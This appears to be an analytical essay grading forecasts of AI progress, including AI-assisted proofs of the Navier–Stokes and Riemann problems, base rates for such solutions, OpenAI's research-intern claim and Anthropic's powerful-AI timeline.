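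Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted in July 2025 how fast AI would advance in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts thought the problems needed new concepts and doubted that language models could produce them. One mathematician pointed out that a gifted student can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it.

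To resolve the panel's question, Murphy and colleagues required a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone had found a solution, and five specialists would judge whether AI had helped substantially. These criteria were stricter than they looked. Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, looked up the Clay Institute's rules and found that it recognises a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. He therefore gave only a 2% probability for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

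AI solved two of the problems in 2026, but the 2027 question will still resolve as "no" if the Clay Institute keeps to its rules. Todd considers his 7% forecast "woefully off", but a "no" would give it an excellent Brier score of 0.005. Forecasters who ignored the rule and those who relied on it were in effect answering different questions, so the panel's median for 2027 is a poor measure of what experts expected AI to do.

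### What the AI did and what people did

The first of the two solutions concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. In the paper's example, a fluid starts at rest under a smooth external force and forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, while the fluid's energy stays finite.

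OpenAI's staff decided to try the Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of them. They gave some groups of AI agents the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that called for a proof, and others the versions that called for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about frictionless fluids. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems and showed them the new result. The staff also used an AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others.

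The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

OpenAI says that people chose the problem and directed the effort, and the agents did the mathematics. The agents could also build on human work, because they had access to a stored copy of the internet. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had earlier seen that the external force might be used to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used that approach with Anthropic's models and reached a result about frictionless fluids on 15 August.

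On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He took a larger part in this proof than OpenAI's staff had in theirs. According to the summary of his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier setting and then steered the work towards another where he might combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end.

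The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. A program can confirm that each step follows, but *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that people must still check that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library have endorsed the proof.

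The Navier–Stokes result is closer to the strong form of the innovator milestone because AI did nearly all of the mathematics. The Riemann proof fits the weak form because Alpöge guided the work.

### The base rate from human mathematicians

Panellists with low forecasts often argued from the record of one solution in 25 years. A more exact version counts problem-years. By September 2025 six problems had been open for just over 25 years each, and the Poincaré conjecture had been open for about three years before Perelman solved it. That makes about 155 problem-years for one solution, so six open problems should yield 6/155, or about 0.04, solutions a year. If solutions arrive independently at this rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 3.8%. The chance of two or more is:

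1 − e^(−0.0387) × (1 + 0.0387) ≈ 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,400

Mayland thought even this rate was too high, because the problems had existed for about 100 years on average before anyone solved one. Counting those years gives a rate of about one solution per 700 problem-years. But the Clay Institute chose these problems because nobody had solved them by 2000, so the earlier years could not have included a success, and counting them makes the rate too low.

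One success is too few to estimate a rate, so a larger class of problems is useful. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* analyses conjectures that AI Impacts had found on Wikipedia. The proportion still open halves about every 117 years, so each conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any year. For six problems, that gives 0.036 solutions a year, almost the same as the Clay record. Bergal warns that the data are biased in both directions. People may forget old unsolved conjectures, which makes the rate look too high, but they also remember conjectures because they were hard, which makes it look too low.

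The table compares the Clay record, projected forward from September 2025, with the forecasts.

| Deadline | Chance that anyone solves a problem, at the human rate | Median expert: AI solves one or helps | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 8.5% | 10% | 2% |
| End of 2030 | 19% | 20% | 40% |
| End of 2040 | 45% | 60% | 80% |

The median expert's figures for 2027 and 2030 nearly match what one would get by assuming that mathematicians kept their old pace and AI helped with whatever they solved. The AI Impacts respondents were even more cautious. At the human rate, the chance that someone had solved one of the problems would reach 50% in about 2043, eleven years before the respondents expected AI to solve one.

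### Why this base rate gave poor forecasts

The count itself was sound, but it measured how often human mathematicians solve these problems with their usual effort. In 2026 both the solvers and the effort changed. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work by one person. An agent may achieve more or less in an hour than a mathematician does, but no group of mathematicians could put that much time into one problem in a week.

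The age of a problem is also weaker evidence than it seems of how hard it will be for AI. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, which showed that it was very hard for people. Mayland acknowledged this limitation when he mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. He suspected that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

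The calculation also assumes that each problem is solved independently of the others. That was reasonable when different people worked on different problems with different methods, but a better AI model can attempt all of them at once, so once it has solved one, solutions to the others become more likely.

A forecaster could have allowed for this without predicting a breakthrough. Suppose that in 2025 she gave a 10% chance that AI would soon make solutions twenty times as frequent, and a 90% chance that the human rate would continue. The chance of two or more solutions in a year is 18% at the faster rate and 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400, at the human rate. Her overall probability is 0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 0.07%, which is about 1.9%, or 1 in 53. Almost all of that comes from the faster rate, which she thought unlikely. After seeing two solutions in a year, she should be about 96% confident that the rate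 has risen.

Superforecasters updated after the Navier–Stokes proof, but not by enough. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. This was already well above the human rate, which implied about 1% for the rest of the year. One miss at 10% is only weak evidence against them. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

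### Warnings available in 2025

The human rate gives an 8.5% chance by the end of 2027. To raise that to an even chance, a forecaster needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 to 1, far less than the 185 to 1 needed for AI that replaces a research staff by the end of 2028. Some evidence of this kind existed.

People had already underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark whose scores the panel also forecast. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a first-hand account by a contributor to the benchmark, reports that AI solved 2% of the problems at first and was expected to stay below 5% for years, but reached 10% to 25% within months. The experts' low forecasts for later scores show that many of them didn't take this error as a warning that forecasts might be too low again.

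FrontierMath problems have known answers, so a good score didn't show whether AI could find anything new. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, gave some evidence on this. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried it on 67 problems by late May 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of the results in a few months. Finding them was therefore far easier than solving a Millennium problem, but one system had done so across several areas of mathematics.

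Hassabis's statement was a third warning, and Mayland gave it the most weight. Hassabis was almost right about the date, although company leaders' interest in sounding optimistic is a good reason to discount such statements. AI solved Navier–Stokes, the problem that press reports said his company was working on, about 20 months after he spoke, though OpenAI, rather than his company, solved it first. Traders in a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, also did better than the experts. In July 2025 they gave a 55% chance that AI would first solve one of the problems between 2025 and 2029.

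Failed attempts were a poor guide to how soon a proof would come. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and Claude had raised the share proven to do so from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis three months later.

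### METR's study of discovery rates

Famous problems attract disproportionate attention, so they may give a misleading picture of research as a whole. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked instead for changes in the rate of public discoveries of security flaws, mathematical results and faster algorithms. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some errors probably remain.

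Discoveries of security flaws have risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. For the data-transfer program cURL, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June, though 22 of the 36 were low-severity. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly, perhaps because attackers often exploit flaws months after their discovery.

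METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers doesn't show how good they are. Lists of open problems are a better measure. On a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green, people resolved just under two problems a year from 2019 to 2025. In the months after Green revised the list in December 2025, mathematicians and AI systems resolved two more and half of a third. These numbers are too small to establish a new rate. METR itself called the evidence from such lists weak, less than a month before the Navier–Stokes proof.

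METR followed seven measures of progress in algorithms, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware and the time needed to train a small language model. It found no clear acceleration, even in the two measures to which AI had contributed. METR found this puzzling, because AI companies had reported many gains from their own tools, and suggested that the companies may keep their best discoveries secret.

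The best known value of one of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since fallen sharply. The exponent determines how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the value by only 0.0024 in total, to about 2.3713. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This drop is about fifty times as large as the previous six combined. METR's finding of no acceleration in August was thus a poor forecast for November, at least for this measure. However, the new method concerns very large tables and doesn't show that everyday programs have become faster.

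Other forecasts were too high. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that the year would end with at least a million proved conjectures and solved problems. Williams counted 706 significant results in OpenAI's large October release.

### From proofs to laboratories

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check a finished proof. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to write the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra did it in 17 hours. The comparison is rough, since Cook guessed how much harder a research paper is than a textbook, and the 17 hours are elapsed time rather than labour. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, putting a proof into checkable form has become hundreds of times faster.

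An AI system can make many mistakes and still succeed if its ideas can be checked quickly. Suppose one idea in 10,000 works. A computer that tests one idea per second would get through 10,000 in less than three hours, while one laboratory that needs a week for each would take 192 years. An AI with better judgement could propose fewer bad ideas, but it would still have to wait for the experiments.

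Ease of checking doesn't fully explain METR's results. A chess program's strength and a model's training time are also easy to measure, yet METR found no acceleration in either. Success may also depend on how much money people spend on the problem and how much room for improvement is left.

Scientists' reports suggest that testing limits their research. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. A growing backlog could also mean that scientists now write down more weak ideas.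 The survey answers are also estimates rather than measurements of output.

Testing new drugs is particularly slow. Murphy and colleagues gave their panel figures showing that a successful drug took 10.5 years on average to get from its first human trial to approval. If finding a candidate drug takes another five years and AI eliminates that time, the total falls from 15.5 years to 10.5, making development only about 1.5 times as fast. AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. By the end of 2023, 80% to 90% of the AI-discovered drugs that had finished the first phase of trials had passed it, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, much the same as other drugs.

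The panel's forecasts for drugs reflect these delays. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 5% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040, one of the few cases where they were more optimistic than the experts. The error in the mathematics forecasts is a reason to expect faster progress in designing drugs, but only a weak reason to expect faster trials. More broadly, Williams questions whether the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis would extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

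### Solving a problem and understanding it

Many mathematicians object that solved problems are the wrong thing to count, even in mathematics. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

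The Riemann proof supports their point. Mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to need new mathematics that would be useful elsewhere. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true, as most already believed, but they can't yet say why. They may learn more from a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, if it is correct. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it within hours of Alpöge's proof, and others are still checking it.

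Forecasts that predicted a solution too late were still wrong despite this objection, because they were about solving the problem. But a forecast about understanding needs its own resolution criteria, such as whether a leading journal will publish a proof of the Riemann hypothesis of under 1,000 pages by the end of 2030, or whether mathematicians will use ideas from Claude's proof to solve a different well-known problem.

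## Dates announced by OpenAI and Anthropic

Like Hassabis, Sam Altman came close in his forecasts of AI's ability to make discoveries. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could work out novel insights. In October, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he expected "small new discoveries" by 2026 and thought "big ones" were possible by 2028. AI made many small discoveries in 2026, and the Navier–Stokes proof was a big one that came early.

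Mathematicians could check that proof. Most of the other dates OpenAI and Anthropic have announced concern their own research or the general ability of AI, so outsiders have a harder time telling whether the companies met them.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI (2025) set two research targets in a livestream on 28 October. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said it was planning for AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. It wanted to have a "fully automated AI researcher" that could carry out larger projects by itself by March 2028.

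Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman called them plausible but recalled that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". Neither gave a probability, so nobody can score the targets as forecasts. A company may sensibly choose a date it has only a 30% chance of meeting, because a tight deadline makes people work faster.

The targets were also vague. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as preferring to define an automated researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". That is reasonable, since a researcher's job is narrower than everything people do. But OpenAI gave no resolution criteria at the time. The closest thing to criteria is Pachocki's remark, reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that the intern should handle pieces of work from start to finish and reliably propose follow-up experiments.

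On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It now defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is more exact than anything in the livestream, but it doesn't require the system to propose experiments or speed up anyone's research. OpenAI said its tools were speeding up research, but its evidence was the impressions of many staff and figures on how much they used the tools.

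Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Suppose OpenAI was 95% likely to announce success if it had a real research intern, and 50% likely if its system fell slightly short. The announcement would then only about double the odds that OpenAI had a real intern rather than a system that fell slightly short. The measurements OpenAI published with the announcement are better evidence, and Gear Live accepts that they are probably accurate.

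In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown has an interest in the company's success, but he has also worked with the model. His statement leaves out that companies hire interns partly because some become researchers.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours that a person worked. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked, so the ratio more than tripled in a few months.

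The figure measures how long agents run. If an agent spends eight hours fixing a fault that a person could fix in one, OpenAI counts a full agent-workday. If five agents attempt the same experiment and the researcher discards four of the results, OpenAI counts the time of all five. The figure can also understate what agents do. GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, which would have taken people years. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) misreads the figure in its opening as more than three days of research output for every day of human work.

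The figures on success are better evidence of the quality of the work. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and how long a person would have needed. Over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. So even if agents eventually succeeded at every task of this length, they completed fewer than half without intervention. If they succeeded at 80%, the share was below 40%.

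These calculations cover only tasks with a clear outcome, and researchers probably don't give agents tasks they expect the agents to fail. An intervention might also be as small as answering a question. The interventions are consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction, but they show how far the intern is from a system that can work unsupervised for days, especially as OpenAI found that harder tasks needed more steering.

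High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. This suggests that people still direct the research, but OpenAI's own statement that they do is better evidence, because planning takes few words. A manager can choose between two projects in a sentence, and carrying out the chosen one may take 100,000 lines of code. Planning could be a small share of the text even in a laboratory where AI made every decision.

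The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but this is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's computing power had grown too. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Those sums show that the company considers the agents worth running, though it pays less than its customers do.

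The most persuasive evidence that agents are useful may be that researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and that one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. Researchers were choosing agents over free help from available colleagues. This suggests that agents are good at finding faults in software, which saves time but is only one part of research. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures.

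### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system in an essay, which Ryan Greenblatt examines in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025). Powerful AI would have these properties:

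- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult programs from scratch.
- It can do anything that a person working at a computer can do, including directing experiments, and does it better than the most capable people.
- It works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
- The company can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

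AI has already met part of the first condition by proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for more than a century, but the rest of the description requires much more. Greenblatt inferred that powerful AI could do all or virtually all AI research without people, and most other office work that people can do remotely. It would reach the strong innovator milestone and, within companies that do no physical work, much of the strong organisation milestone. He proposed that the forecast would be clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of this by the start of July 2027.

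Anthropic never gave a probability for its forecast, so how wrong it would be if the forecast fails is unclear. Someone who gave it 90% would have a Brier score of 0.81, and someone who gave it 25% would score 0.06. Anthropic wrote in its blog post that it expected powerful AI by then, but told the government only that such systems "could emerge". Amodei had written in his essay that they could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and his own estimate was 6%.

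A miss in July 2027 would be only weak evidence for Greenblatt's forecast over Anthropic's. A forecast of 6% implies a 94% chance of a miss and a forecast of 50% implies a 50% chance, so a miss would favour Greenblatt by less than 2 to 1. Success would favour Anthropic by about 8 to 1.

### Testing the forecast by earlier milestones

To test Anthropic's forecast before March 2027, Greenblatt worked out what AI would have to be able to do in 2026 if steady progress were to produce powerful AI by then. He took the sequence of events from AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in spring 2025. He estimated that AI in October 2025 had reached the level the scenario described for June 2025. The scenario took 27 months from that level to reach something like powerful AI, but Anthropic's date left only 17, so events would have to move about 1.6 times as fast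 as in AI 2027.

The speed-ups in the table are for research engineers, who build and run the software for AI research. A speed-up of 3 means AI is as valuable to the company as having all its research engineers work three times as fast.

| Date | What Anthropic's forecast required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Speed-up of 1.8; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day | Nearly met on METR's tests, but not in everyday work at OpenAI |
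| June 2026 | Speed-up of almost 3; AI completes most two-week tasks | Task length not met |
| September 2026 | Speed-up of 5; AI completes most tasks that take many months | Task length not met |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No company has announced it |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

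Greenblatt guessed that in March, AI's time horizon on real engineering tasks inside a company was about half its horizon on METR's tests. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Half of that is about six hours, just short of a working day. OpenAI's figures suggest a shorter horizon, because agents there completed fewer than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. They also make it very unlikely that AI could complete most two-week tasks in June.

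Greenblatt wrote that by September AI would do the job of a junior research engineer with a little management, and would complete 90% of the tasks that take a person a few weeks. OpenAI announced its research intern that same month. The similar job title alone doesn't show that Anthropic's forecast was on schedule, because the intern would also have to meet the 90% threshold.

The speed-ups are harder to check. Kwa's estimate of 2.83 for Anthropic is close to the June milestone, but he derived it from how much code staff produced, and engineers who write three times as much code are not necessarily three times as valuable.

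In 2025, Greenblatt doubted the milestones mainly because of the speed they required. Going from one-day tasks in March to two-week tasks in June is a tenfold increase in working hours, or a doubling about every 27 days, whereas he expected a doubling about every five and a half months. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of a break in METR's trend. The trend had held for six years, so the rule gives a chance of 2/(6 + 2 + 1), or 22%, that it would break within two more years. If half of the possible breaks are upward, the chance of an upward break is 11%. Even 11% is too high for powerful AI, because most upward breaks would be much smaller than the one Anthropic's forecast required.

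Greenblatt was right about the milestones but too cautious about progress overall. He expected time horizons to reach 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured an 80% horizon of just over three hours in May 2026. He expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, but it reached that level by July 2026.

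A comparison with the AI 2027 scenario gives a similar result. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities in the scenario had moved at about 65% of its pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Anthropic's forecast required about 160% of the scenario's pace. Greenblatt had expected progress three to four times slower than that, or 40% to 53%. Actual progress was faster than he expected but less than half as fast as Anthropic's date required.

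If the two sides disagree sharply about a milestone, missing it should change a forecast more than missing the final deadline does. Suppose someone gave powerful AI a 50% chance, and thought the June milestone had an 80% chance of being met if powerful AI was on the way and a 10% chance otherwise. Missing it multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, which lowers 50% to 18%. Meeting a milestone should likewise raise a forecast. Greenblatt said he would have raised his own estimate from 6% to about 15% if the June milestone had been met.

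A weakness of this test is that Greenblatt set the milestones. Anthropic published none, and it could reply that it expected a sudden breakthrough instead of steady progress. Greenblatt estimated that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend happen about once every ten years, so that reply would make early 2027 look even less likely.

### The forecast about 90% of code

Amodei made one forecast with a much nearer deadline. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) traces it to a Council on Foreign Relations event in New York on 10 March 2025, where he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months.

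He did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant the world's, AI was still well short of 90% at the September 2025 deadline. Greenblatt thought in November 2025 that even at Anthropic, AI wrote less than 90% of the code that engineers added to the company's programs, though probably more than half. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the vast majority of the people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley programmed entirely through AI. This is only his impression, but it suggests that the forecast came true for this group within about 14 months.

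The forecast also implied a smaller speed-up than it seemed to. An engineer might spend 30% of her time writing code and the rest on design, testing and meetings. If AI takes over 90% of the writing and she spends no time checking its work, her tasks take 73% as long as before, making her 1.37 times as fast. If it takes over all of the writing, she is still only 1.43 times as fast. In autumn 2025 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, although it was already writing much of their code.

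According to Webmatrices, Amodei said in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026 that AI would take over software engineering in about six months. Webmatrices treats these as one prediction with a moving deadline. That is a little unfair to the March 2025 prediction, which was that AI would write 90% of the code, because AI can do that without taking over the rest of an engineer's job. But a forecaster who repeats a deadline after missing it should at least explain what went wrong the first time.

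### Clark's estimate for AI that builds its successor

Clark's May 2026 essay is more useful to a forecaster because it states probabilities. He gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model could train its own successor without human help. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. If 2027 passes without such a model, these figures imply a 43% chance for 2028, since 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points fall in that year.

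Clark's estimates are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's forecast. Powerful AI, as Greenblatt reads it, could do all of AI research, so if Clark gives that a 30% chance by the end of 2027, he must give powerful AI a lower chance by mid-2027. In September 2025, Clark still stood by something like the company's forecast. One of Greenblatt's readers called the forecast a slightly stale "company line" and guessed that Anthropic would revise it or quietly stop mentioning it.

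Clark relies on many benchmarks that moved in the same direction:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real faults in software (SWE-Bench) | about 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, 2026 |
| Reproducing the results of research papers (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
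| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up on the last test. In PostTrainBench, the test closest to what Clark is forecasting, AI agents train small language models to perform better. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April, compared with 51% for the versions human teams produced.

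Clark admits that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to consider the trend across all of them. But these benchmarks all test work that a computer can score quickly. They show that AI can do a great deal of engineering, not that engineering is enough for AI to improve itself. Clark argues separately that it is. He thinks AI has mostly advanced because people made systems larger, found what broke and fixed it, and that ideas as original as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have been rare. If he is right, an AI that could do only the routine work could still improve itself, though more slowly.

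He gave only 30% for 2027 because he doubted AI's originality. At the time, his best examples of AI creativity were modest. In one, mathematicians ran a Google model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came within seven months of his essay, so by his own reasoning the chance for 2027 should now be higher. How much higher depends on whether originality in mathematics carries over to AI research, where a computer can test small ideas quickly but a full-size training run is slow and very expensive.

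As a starting point for judging the 60%, Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 3/371, or 0.8%, chance of AGI in the three years from the start of 2026. Raising that to 60% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 184 to 1. The ratio needed is somewhat lower for a model that can train its successor, which is an easier target than AGI. The benchmarks are probably still not strong enough evidence, because Claude models achieved three of the four later results in the table and the results are therefore far from independent.

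### Interest and inside knowledge

Company leaders gain from optimistic dates. In the livestream where OpenAI announced its research targets, Altman also disclosed about $1.4 trillion in commitments for computing infrastructure and said the company would need much more if Pachocki's work succeeded. People who believe in an automated researcher by 2028 are more likely to lend OpenAI the money. Anthropic gave its forecast in advice to a government, and an early date makes such advice more urgent.

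Companies can have incentives to make cautious forecasts as well as optimistic ones. Anthropic reportedly projected $70 billion of revenue for 2028, which one of Greenblatt's readers thought far too little for a company that expected powerful AI in 2027. Another replied that companies prefer financial targets they can beat. The evidence so far favours the second reader, because Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion by September 2026. Anthropic underestimated its sales even though it was too optimistic about how soon powerful AI was likely to arrive.

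Leaders also see models months before outsiders do, and they can help meet their own targets by directing staff and computing power towards them. These advantages are greatest for forecasts about the next few months. A leader who forecasts an event three years away has to extend trends like everyone else. Clark writes that his 60% comes mainly from public information, so readers have no reason to give it extra weight because of his position. Greenblatt also knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, which is some evidence that the company's internal information didn't make that conclusion unavoidable.

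### How far to discount a company's dates

Todd found that, over the previous 18 months, things company leaders expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. He suggests correcting for this, which implies multiplying the leaders' forecast times by between one and three.

The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger tracks prominent predictions, and its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems harsher. By August it had graded five predictions as settled, and only the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Five prominent predictions are a small and skewed sample. The two findings are compatible, because the website counts a forecast that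 comes true six months late as a miss.

| Claim | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | 10 months | 10 months, by OpenAI's grading | 1 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem (Hassabis) | 18 months | 20 months | 1.1 |
| AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | about 14 months at leading companies | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| Powerful AI | about 24 months | at least 21 months so far | unknown |

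The first three claims fit Todd's range fairly well, but the range is probably too narrow because he looked back over only 18 months. The record so far contains only the promises that came true quickly. If a leader promised in spring 2025 that something would arrive within six months and it actually takes four years, its delay can't be counted yet.

A leader who expects something in six months has often seen an unfinished version of it, and most of what remains is the steady work that Armstrong and Sotala called grind. A longer-range promise, such as an automated researcher, depends on systems that nobody has yet built. Nobody yet knows the ratio of actual to predicted time for predictions that large, such as Herbert Simon's claim that machines would be able to do all human work.

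OpenAI allowed 29 months for its automated researcher. If the discount did apply, the system would take one to three times as long, arriving between March 2028 and January 2033. If every multiple from one to three is equally likely, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2028, 38 months after the livestream, is about 16%.

That calculation assumes the system is merely late. Clark thinks that if AI cannot build its own successor by the end of 2028, which has a 40% chance by his figures, current methods have a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix with new ideas. If the discount applies only in the other 60% of cases, the chance of OpenAI's automated researcher by the end of 2028 falls to about 9%. That figure is for a researcher working under human supervision, which is easier to build than one that replaces the staff.

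## Measurements of whether AI is speeding up AI research

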